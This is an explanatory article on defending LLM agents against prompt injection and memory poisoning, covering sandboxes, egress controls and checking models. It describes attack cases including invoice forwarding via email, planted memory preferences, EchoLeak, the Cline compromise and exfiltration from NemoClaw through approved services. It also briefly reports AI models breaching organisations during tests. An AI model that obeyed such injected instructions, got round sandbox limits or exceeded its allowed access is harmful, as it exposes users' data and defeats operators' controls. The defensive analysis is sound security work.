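# Defending LLM agents against prompt injection and memory poisoning: sandboxes, checking models, data controls and zero trust

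## How do hostile instructions enter an agent, and how do they persist?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or run code. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator and user. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In memory poisoning, a related attack, the attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's long-term notes, so that the agent acts on it in later sessions.

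According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. The early attackers were users trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Indirect injection followed in 2023 and made the user the victim. One poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. Engineers have responded with four kinds of defence: they confine the agent while it runs, have other models check it, control the data it reads and writes, or authorise each of its actions separately.

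### The agent loop

An imaginary accounts agent at a mid-sized company reads the accounts department's email, queries an invoice database, runs Python for calculations, sends email, and keeps a memory of staff preferences. A clerk asks it which of the morning's emails dispute an invoice.

The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) lists its contents in OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant with persistent memory: the user's query, external data, the conversation so far, retrieved memories and the results of earlier tool calls. The context normally also includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool. The model reads all this as one sequence and produces more text. If that text has the form of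 a tool call, such as a request for all messages since midnight, the software executes it with the agent's credentials and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and produces the next step, perhaps a database query for an invoice number in one of the emails. The loop runs until the model produces an answer for the clerk.

The model doesn't access the mailbox or the database directly. It produces text and ordinary software acts on it, so a defender can intervene between the two. The loop also makes the agent vulnerable, because once the mail tool returns the morning's messages, they sit in the same context as the clerk's question, and a stranger's words can influence every later step. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may work without any direct input from the user.

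### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Programs query most databases in SQL. A careless program pastes a visitor's input into the middle of an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the value (find the invoices where the customer is "?"), and the database fixes the command's structure before the program supplies the value. The database can then treat whatever the visitor typed only as a customer's name.

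This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that natural language has no such grammar. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point about the model's internals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data.

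Developers can still try to make the model distinguish instructions from data by putting external content between markers, training the model to prefer its operator's instructions, or screening for suspicious text. David C accepts that some of this makes attacks harder, but doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements that support him. In these, Zverev and colleagues found that current models don't usably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes them do so.

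Even a better-trained agent would face another difficulty, because people want the accounts agent to follow some instructions from strangers. For example, a useful agent will often carry out a customer's emailed request for a second copy of an invoice. Whether such a request is legitimate or an attack depends on whether the customer has the authority to make it, and the agent cannot determine that from the wording of the email.

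Brodt and colleagues think the comparison with SQL also understates the harm. SQL injection mostly damages the database, while prompt injection can do whatever the application's permissions and tools allow. Its results are also less predictable, because a model may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, whereas a database engine gives the same result for the same input. David C advises treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, designers should treat whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools as the worst case.

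### The entry points

An entry point is any channel by which text from an attacker can reach the agent. The accounts agent has six.

| Entry point | Who can write there | In the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's turn | The user, and anyone who gets the user to paste text or click a link that fills in a request | A clerk pastes in a supplier's letter |
| Retrieved documents and web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit them | A supplier's page of payment terms |
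| Tool results | Anyone whose words the tool returns | Incoming email, or a free-text field in the invoice database |
| Tool descriptions and installable skills | The publisher of the tool or skill | A third-party add-on for currency conversion |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text reached the agent in an earlier session | A saved "preference" about invoices |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who has already injected the other agent | A purchasing agent passes on an order |

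Some of these look safer than they are. The invoice database belongs to the company, but customers can write to it if they can fill in a delivery note. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as content, yet the model reads them before it opens any email. The same goes for skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to extend an agent. Attacks can also use images or audio, and Brodt and colleagues review demonstrations of both.

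The user's own turn is hard to classify. Narisetty and colleagues follow the usual practice in the field, trusting the system prompt and the user's direct input and treating everything else in the table as hostile. They concede that this can be wrong. If a clerk pastes in a supplier's letter, the letter gets the same authority as the user's own words, and any defence that relies on knowing who said what will wrongly assume that the user wrote it.

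### One session or many: attacks A and B

Suppose an attacker sends the accounts department an email that looks like a routine bookkeeping notice but includes an instruction to forward copies of all outgoing invoices to an outside address. The clerk asks the agent to work through the inbox and send out the day's invoices. The agent reads the notice, the model produces an extra call to the mail tool for each invoice, and the software executes those calls from the company's own account. Call this attack A. The attacker gets customers' names, amounts and due dates, which are most of what they need to write a convincing fake payment demand.

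Attack A lasts until the session ends and the software discards the context. The next session starts clean unless the agent opens the same email again. An administrator can end the attack by finding and deleting the email.

In attack B the attacker sends much the same email, but the text leads the agent to save the instruction in its memory as a user preference: the accounts team likes copies of outgoing invoices to go to this address. (Agent designs differ in how they decide what to save.) Three weeks later a clerk asks the agent to send an invoice, the software loads the saved preferences into the context, and the agent sends the copy. It may do so for months. Deleting the original email no longer stops this, and someone who examines the later session will find no hostile message in it, only a preference that appears to come from the user instead of a stranger.

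Brodt and colleagues use the term promptware for prompts that behave like malware, and they make persistence the fourth of its seven stages. They distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that does not. In the accounts agent, a hostile note that the software fetches only when a request resembles it would appear occasionally, while a preference that loads at the start of each session would be present every time. Of the thirty-six studies and incidents they examined, the number that passed through four or more stages is at least twenty-one in their abstract but fifteen in their introduction, so the exact count deserves little weight. They also report a trend from three stages in early attacks to five in recent ones.

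### Documented cases

Attacks much like Attack A have been possible in real products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's internal data. An outsider without an account could use one crafted email to make Copilot send them internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The exploit got past Microsoft's classifier for injected text, and then past the product's restrictions on links and outside content. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Willison says the flaw involved a combination he calls the lethal trifecta, which the accounts agent also has: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

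An agent may warn its owner only after it has acted on a hostile instruction. Researchers at Salt Labs sent a hidden prompt to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus treated the email's contents as instructions from the start, and only a separate safety mechanism interrupted it. When the researchers disguised the prompt better, Manus ran their harmless test code and notified the owner afterwards. The company behind Manus has since fixed that flaw.

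The Cline incident of February 2026 reached the public. Cline is an open-source coding tool, and in December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent to sort the bug reports ("issues") that users file on GitHub. Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), who found the flaw, says in *Clinejection* that the agent ran with broad privileges and that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the entry point was an issue's title and that the agent could run shell commands and write files. Khan published on February 9, after Cline had not responded to his disclosure. On February 17 somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking them and stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of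 about 4,000 downloads, which need not mean 4,000 machines.

It is not entirely certain that the theft began with an injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies a specific issue as the entry point, while the AI Incident Database says that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection and a second weakness, in the project's build system, to obtain the credentials. Cline called the OpenClaw installation non-malicious and said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed. The unauthorised release is not in dispute. The bug-sorting agent did not need privileges that could help an attacker reach the project's publishing credentials.

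The closest real-world parallel to attack B comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 distinct prompts to try to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The text therefore entered through the user's turn, which most designs trust. All the companies were real businesses, including one security vendor, and free tools exist to generate such buttons. These figures count attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Attack B needs the same route into memory, but would plant a forwarding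 address instead of a recommendation.

### How common injections are on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had the Gemini model classify the hits, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts at search promotion, and attempts by site owners to guide or repel AI visitors. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no absolute numbers.

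In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Two indexes of internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as headers and comments, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

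About 8,900 of the injections tried to disrupt the AI system reading the page, usually by making it output rubbish, and about 4,100 tried to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 tried to extract data. In the study's 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Developers often strip a page to plain text before a model reads it, and this result suggests that doing so removes cues that help the model.

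These figures are a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently, and would miss the bookkeeping notice in attack A. Public web pages also differ from a company's inbox, where an attacker can write for one particular agent, and summarising a page is a milder test than running an agent with a mail tool. The low share of theft applies to the web in late 2025. By August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents.

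### Boundaries, monitors and measures

A trust boundary separates the components a design relies on from those it assumes may be hostile. For the accounts agent, the system prompt and the software that executes tool calls are trusted, and incoming email is not. The model is harder to place. Its output reflects the wishes of the operator and the clerk until it reads the inbox, after which it may reflect those of anyone who sent an email. A cautious design therefore stops relying on the model once the model has read untrusted text.

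Many deployments draw no such line. Akhond and colleagues went through more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and the security issues in its code repository, kept 162 posts and 180 issues, and identified 521 instances of known software weaknesses in them. The most common involved access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. The researchers found a pattern of trust boundaries failing along the whole path from input to action, though they relied on reports from users and developers and did not confirm that the weaknesses were exploitable.

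If the model cannot hold the boundary, ordinary software outside it has to enforce the rules, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt. The classical form of this is the reference monitor, which checks every access against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues restate the three requirements that the computer scientist James Anderson set for it: the system must invoke it on every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. In the accounts agent, a monitor on the mail tool might allow an invoice to go only to the customer's address in the database. Attack A then fails even if it deceives the model, and so does attack B, as long as the agent cannot change that address.

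The same rule would block a clerk who wants to send an invoice to a customer's auditor, so a test of a defence needs to measure both attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. Narisetty and colleagues cite results on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that plants injections in an agent's everyday tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules, reportedly cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. With CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, the agent reportedly completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence.

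Papers differ in what they count as an attempt, which can greatly change the success rate they report. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, Narisetty and colleagues quote a success rate of 4.7% when the attacker had one try in a coding environment, 33.6% with ten tries and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker can easily send a hundred emails. Success rates also depend on whether the attacker designed the attack against the defence being tested or took it from a fixed test set.

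Four defenses place barriers against attacks A and B at different points. A runtime sandbox surrounds the processes that execute the agent's code and tools. A checking model sits between what the agent reads or proposes and what the software then does. Data controls apply to the stores the agent reads and writes and to the paths between them. Zero trust places a barrier before each action.

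## What can a runtime sandbox stop, and what gets through it?

A runtime sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Engineers who put an agent in one assume that an attacker may already control what the model produces. The harm then depends on what the agent's code and tools can reach. The same limits apply whether the hostile text came from an email, a web page or a tool description.

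The accounts agent's Python tool needs confining most. The clerk wants Python to add up invoices, but a script can also open files, start other programs and contact servers. The software around the model could check each script before running it, but NVIDIA's AI Red Team, employees who attack systems to find their weaknesses, considers such checks too weak. According to the team's January 2026 *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor any further process that the command launches. Attackers often use this gap to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Rules in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

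Banning dangerous commands doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers can exploit ordinary ones. The same team later spent six months assessing agents, and NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that developers constantly need to run tests and install packages. An attacker who can influence what the agent tests or installs can use either command to run any code they like.

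### How strongly to isolate the code

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs can access them only through requests called system calls. Isolation techniques differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the confined code can still call.

| Technique | What the confined code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on files and system calls | The kernel, and any file or device the rules leave open | Some programs stop working |
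| Container | The kernel | Someone has to build and update the container's files |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs stop working |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Memory for a second kernel, and time to start it |

Operating-system rules are the lightest option. On Linux, the Landlock feature restricts the paths a process can open, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. The bubblewrap tool gives a process a reduced view of the file system. Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt. With such rules, the accounts agent's Python code could read one folder of exported invoices, write to a temporary folder and open nothing else.

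These rules barely slow programs down, but they break some software. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic warns that Docker does not work inside the sandbox and that most database drivers cannot connect from it, even to an approved server. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. A script that queried the invoice database directly would probably have to run that way. Keeping the database tool separate and giving the script only the rows it needs would be safer.

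A container gives a program its own files and a separate view of the machine. Code inside cannot see the host's files or processes unless somebody gives it access. It still calls the host's kernel, so NVIDIA puts Docker containers in the same class as Seatbelt and bubblewrap. A flaw in the shared kernel could let the code take over the whole machine. This matters more for agents than for most software because they routinely run code that nobody has reviewed.

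gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the confined code's system calls and handles most of them itself, so far fewer reach the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a way through what remains of the host's defences. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation.

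A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, leave out most of the devices a normal computer needs, and Kata Containers lets developers manage them much like containers. NVIDIA recommends this level of isolation and says its overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends on calls to the model. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems reasonable for an accounts agent that runs a few short calculations per request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also advises virtual machines, with separate environments for users whose data must not mix.

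The longer a sandbox is kept, the more it can expose to an attacker who gets in. Over months, it can collect cached passwords, files from finished projects and half-forgotten scripts. To limit this, operators can create a new sandbox for each task and destroy it afterwards, or rebuild a longer-lived one on a schedule.

### Files, network addresses and credentials

Strong isolation protects the host from code that tries to escape, but it doesn't restrict access the operator has granted on purpose. A sandbox therefore also needs rules for files, network traffic and credentials.

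The most important file rules limit which files sandboxed code can write to. Many computers run certain files automatically, for example whenever a user opens a terminal. If sandboxed code can edit one of these files, an attacker can add commands that run outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal, without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Agents add more files of this kind. They load settings and standing instructions at the start of a session, and many have "hooks", which are commands that run automatically on certain events.

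Egress control limits where data may be sent from a system. In a strict design, the confined process has no network route except to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. The proxy compares each requested destination with an allow-list and refuses the rest. A process that ignores the proxy gets no connection at all. Two details are easy to miss:

- Looking up a server's name can leak data, because the name itself can contain it. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers.
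- An approved name may lead to an internal address, including services inside a cloud provider's network that supply infrastructure details. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their agents' proxies check for this, with some exceptions.

An allow-list normally filters by destination, so it can't distinguish an invoice going to a customer from one going to a thief if both travel through the same service. Most web traffic is also encrypted, and a simple proxy checks only the name of the server. Anthropic warns that code inside its sandbox may be able to use this to reach unapproved hosts. A more capable proxy can decrypt the traffic and apply rules to individual requests, such as allowing an agent to read from a code-hosting service but blocking it from posting there. Someone has to write those rules for each service, and reviewing the content is harder still.

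File and network rules work best together. Anthropic points out that an agent that can read everything and has no network limits can send out the user's login keys, and that limiting only the network may leave the agent able to change the system to get a connection.

Credentials need their own protection because they also work outside the sandbox. If the accounts agent's mail password is in a file that Python can read, an attacker who steals it can use it from another computer for as long as it remains valid. One remedy is a broker, a separate program that supplies short-lived credentials for a single purpose. Alternatively, the agent can hold a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password only in requests to the correct server.

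NVIDIA reports that in some assessments, egress rules prevented its testers from sending secrets out over the network, but the agent could still read the credentials. The testers manipulated the agent over several exchanges until it put the credentials in its chat replies. The network rules already allow data to leave through a chat window, as they do through an email tool.

Neither remedy stops an attacker from misusing a credential through the agent. An attacker who never learns the mail password can still have the agent send mail with it. With separation, though, this misuse ends when the operator switches the agent off.

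### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA wrote its January 2026 guidance for coding agents, but most of it applies to any agent that runs code. It makes three controls mandatory and recommends six more. In the table, the workspace is the folder the agent is working in, and MCP (the Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

| Control | Status | Reason |
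|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | An attacker could otherwise remove data or control the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Files elsewhere may run automatically, which allows escape and persistence |
| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks, skills and local MCP tools often run outside the sandbox |
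| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Other files help an attacker explore the machine and find secrets |
| Sandbox the whole application and everything it starts | Recommended | Many products confine only shell commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Confined code could exploit a flaw in a shared one |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | An attacker could reuse a saved approval |
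| Supply only the secrets that the current task needs | Recommended | A hijacked agent can use every secret it can reach |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code and credentials accumulate |

The mandatory controls deal with attacks that need no special skill. For example, a few lines of script can upload a folder if the network is open, and one edit to a writable startup file is enough to escape the sandbox. The recommended controls mostly address the remaining risks, such as kernel flaws and secrets already inside the sandbox.

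For everyday use, the guidance suggests a layered policy. The company sets a list of forbidden files that no user can unlock. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may carry out a few named operations elsewhere. Everything else requires the user's approval. The layers are meant partly to keep approval requests rare, because people who see too many stop reading them.

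The guidance is strictest about configuration files. It recommends blocking the agent from changing them, even with the user's approval, so users have to make any changes by hand. Otherwise, a poisoned hook in a shared code project would reach everyone who copies the project.

The guidance explicitly excludes risks from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it leaves to users. None of the nine controls will help if a hostile email makes the accounts agent report the wrong total.

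The list is based on the team's professional experience. NVIDIA does not say how many attacks each control stopped, and it also develops its own sandbox. Its later assessments describe what happened under attack. Where egress limits were strict, the testers could not open a direct connection to the machine and had to work through the agent, maintaining its state, getting past output filters and restarting sessions when it began to refuse. NVIDIA says this slowed the testers down and made the results less reliable. Most of these agents took messages through chat, so the testers could talk to them repeatedly. An outsider who can only email the accounts agent has less to work with, though they can send many emails.

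The later report also puts a different control first, which is to restrict who can interact with the agent. NVIDIA found agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. Restricting access is sound advice for the accounts agent's chat window but cannot cover its inbox, where it has to read messages from new customers.

### OpenShell, Codex and Claude Code

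NVIDIA's OpenShell is a general sandbox for agents, and the company's NemoClaw package runs the OpenClaw assistant inside it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents with their own sandboxes. The comparison below draws on NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

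| | OpenShell | Codex on a user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | The whole agent | Commands the model generates | Shell commands and the processes they start |
| State at first use | On | On | Off |
| Network | Blocks a connection unless destination, port and program match a rule | Off | Starts with no approved domains and asks about new ones |
| Where code can write | Listed working folders | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
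| Own settings files | Depends on the paths in the policy | Read-only project configuration folders | Blocks writes, with no exceptions for single files |

OpenShell has an unusually specific network rule that lets an operator allow one program to reach a code-hosting service and block all other programs from it. Its proxy uses the kernel to identify the program making each connection. The proxy also records a fingerprint of each program at its first connection and blocks later connections if someone has replaced the program. For calls to the language model, a gateway outside the sandbox adds the access key, so the agent never receives it.

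Two of OpenShell's defaults are weaker than this suggests. Operators can add rules about individual web requests, such as allowing reads but not writes, but by default OpenShell logs violations and still forwards the traffic. This avoids breaking the agent's work with untested rules, but a request that steals data will be logged rather than blocked until the operator changes the setting. OpenShell's file restrictions depend on a kernel feature called Landlock. If the machine's kernel lacks it, the sandbox by default starts without those restrictions and issues a high-severity warning. Where that gap is unacceptable, NVIDIA advises a stricter mode in which the sandbox refuses to start.

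Codex takes a simpler approach and turns network access off by default. If a user turns it on, commands have unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy with an allow-list. In the cloud version, Codex can download software and use secrets the user has configured during setup. It removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows network access. Codex's web search normally uses an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to hostile text, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

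OpenAI (2026) also describes how its staff run Codex. Administrators approve some domains in advance and block others, including a public text-sharing site. Unfamiliar domains require approval, and a second model can grant low-risk requests to leave the sandbox. The company keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store. It also exports logs of the agent's tool use and network decisions, which its security staff use to investigate alerts. OpenAI does not say how many attacks this setup has stopped.

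The sandbox in Claude Code has the most important gap in coverage, because Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, its hooks and its local MCP tools all run outside it. The file tools follow separate permission rules, while the hooks and local MCP tools have the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can also read nearly every file on the computer, including credential files, until the user lists those files for protection. For listed credentials, the user can choose to give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value. Anthropic explains that users who want one boundary around everything can run the whole program in a container or in a standalone version of the sandbox.

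If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it, which a person, another model or an existing rule can approve, depending on the settings. Administrators can disable both behaviours. An accounts department that treats the sandbox as a security requirement should do so, because an attacker who can make a command fail may otherwise get a second attempt with fewer restrictions.

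### Data left NemoClaw through approved services

These manuals describe how the sandboxes should behave. Researchers at the security company Lasso tested one of them, NemoClaw, to find out what an attacker could do inside it. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In both, the hostile code arrived in software that the agent installed while carrying out an ordinary request.

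In the first demonstration, the code used a code-hosting service allowed by the default policy to send out the agent's configuration file, which held OpenClaw credentials and access keys in plain text. OpenClaw raised an alarm only after the data had gone. In the second, the code looked for services that the policy permitted and used one to send out a record of recent commands. It kept running, so it could repeat the theft. It also changed SOUL.md, which holds OpenClaw's standing instructions. OpenClaw loads that file in each session, so the change would affect later work on unrelated tasks. OpenClaw gave no warning in this demonstration.

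Pearl found that OpenShell applied its rules correctly and that the data travelled only by approved routes. With those rules, OpenShell could check that a permitted program was contacting a permitted service, but not whether the user wanted that file sent there. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl disputes that OpenShell limited the impact in these scenarios.

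Both positions have merit. OpenShell's documentation states that each allowed destination is a possible route for stolen data, so the attack exploited a documented limit. The sandbox also reduced the harm substantially by keeping the attack away from the host. In TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl says that without such a layer the same attack would have reached the rest of the computer, including browser cookies and cloud credentials. But this protection does little for a user whose most valuable keys were inside the sandbox, and "outside the scope" is a poor answer to someone who installed NemoClaw to make OpenClaw safe.

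The test used an early alpha version of NemoClaw, which the researchers changed by hand in four ways, including installing a program that the default policy mentioned but the package lacked, and adding a program to the rule for the chat service. Pearl says ordinary users would make the same changes and that later versions have resolved three of the four. Lasso sells protection for AI systems, which gives it a reason to stress what sandboxes miss. Still, any sandbox that allows uploads to a public service will have the same weakness, so the main finding doesn't depend on the alpha version's defects.

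The results look less surprising in light of NVIDIA's own guidance. Its Red Team had made it mandatory to block an agent from changing its own configuration, but the agent could do so in the version Pearl tested. The team had also recommended keeping secrets away from the agent, but here they were in a file it could read. Tighter settings would have stopped parts of both demonstrations.

Many people use OpenClaw because it can revise its own instructions as it learns what they want, and locking SOUL.md would prevent that. Pearl told TechTalks that changes to the file could be allowed only through a separate tool outside the agent's reach, which would be safer but slower to use. He would also add a check where data leaves the sandbox. It would track whether outgoing data came from a sensitive file, and use a second model only in doubtful cases to assess whether the transfer matched the user's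 request. This check goes beyond what a sandbox does because it depends on the content and purpose of the transfer.

NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* divides the responsibility in a similar way. NemoClaw handles isolation, network policy, file restrictions and credentials, and leaves detecting prompt injection to OpenClaw. OpenClaw looks for known phrases, removes invisible characters and puts markers around outside content. NemoClaw therefore adds no protection against the model following a hostile instruction, but it can restrict the actions the model then takes.

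Attackers can also target programs that the agent relies on but the sandbox doesn't protect. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* reports that in August 2026, researchers at Oasis Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take full control of the local model server that NemoClaw can set up. A single visit to a malicious website could trigger it. The agent's sandbox did not protect that server, and an attacker who controls the server can manipulate the agent without hiding instructions in an email.

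Containment can also fail without any injected text, because of the agent's own conduct. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In August, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

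### Attacks A and B inside a sandbox

Suppose the company now runs the accounts agent with all nine of NVIDIA's controls. Python runs in a fresh virtual machine for each task, the network rules allow only the company's mail server and the invoice database, and the mail password stays with a broker.

In attack A, the agent obeys the bookkeeping notice and uses its mail tool to send the attacker a copy of an invoice. The tool connects to the company's own mail server, which has to be on the allow-list because the agent couldn't send any invoices without it. The egress rule permits the connection, the broker supplies the password as it would for any other message, and the mail server delivers the copy to the attacker. The virtual machine doesn't help, because the attack never runs any Python.

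The sandbox does stop more ambitious versions of the attack. If the notice led the agent to write a script that collected files from the accounts computer and uploaded them to an unknown server, the script could read few files and could not reach the server. The attacker also could not take the mail password and use it elsewhere. They could get only what the agent can read and send by email.

A rule that invoices can go only to the customer's address in the database would still stop attack A, but it has to check the mail tool's arguments. A network rule that names the mail server can't limit who receives the mail. OpenShell's more detailed web rules have a similar problem when the tool puts the recipient inside the message, because permission to use the sending function covers every recipient.

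Attack B instead gets through because the agent needs write access to its memory to save preferences. The email leads the agent to save the forwarding instruction as a preference. A file rule can protect the settings folder and leave the memory folder open. But it can't distinguish a clerk's real preference for a date format from an attacker's instruction, because the same program writes both to the same place as short pieces of text.

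Rebuilding the sandbox would erase the instruction only if the agent's memory were stored inside it. Most operators would keep the memory in permanent storage outside the sandbox, since staff would otherwise have to repeat their preferences after every rebuild. Each new sandbox would then load the old memory, including the attacker's address. Three weeks later, the agent could start in a clean virtual machine and still send the next invoice to the attacker through the approved mail server.

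## Can other models catch an attack that the agent misses?

The sandbox let the attacker's copy of the invoice through because a network rule does not depend on what the clerk wanted. A language model can estimate the clerk's intent, so some designs add a checking model, a second model that can stop a step before the software executes it.

These designs assume that an attack leaves a trace, either in the text the agent reads or in how it behaves afterwards, and that whatever misled the agent won't also mislead the checker. It's hard to be confident of the second assumption, because the checker is usually the same kind of model as the agent and sometimes the same model.

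### Screening what the agent reads

The most direct approach is to have a model read each email before the agent does. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ordinary commercial model and a carefully written prompt. The model decides whether the text contains an injection and, if it does, copies out the injected words. Conventional code then finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent receives the rest of the email and continues its task.

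Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, which simulates four agents that handle banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 attack cases. They ran each case with four standard attack wordings and counted an attack as successful if any of the four worked. Without a defence, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 54.5% of cases. With PromptArmor, the rate was 0.5% or lower whether the screening model was GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. The three screening models missed between 0.13% and 0.47% of the contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.56% of the clean ones.

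In one of these tests, GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the screen. As the agent it followed the injected instructions in more than half the attacks, but as the screen it missed only 0.13% of contaminated results. So a model can follow an injected instruction while working on a task and still recognise the same instruction when it is only asked to look for one. This is the best evidence that a checker need not make the same mistakes as the agent, though Shi and colleagues accept that the screening model is itself still vulnerable to injection.

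Detection accuracy depends heavily on the model and the wording of its prompt. The older GPT-3.5, which had not learned the term "prompt injection", missed 60% of contaminated results. Adding a definition to its prompt cut the misses to 16% but raised false alarms from almost nothing to 11%. The smallest Qwen3 model wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of contaminated ones. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

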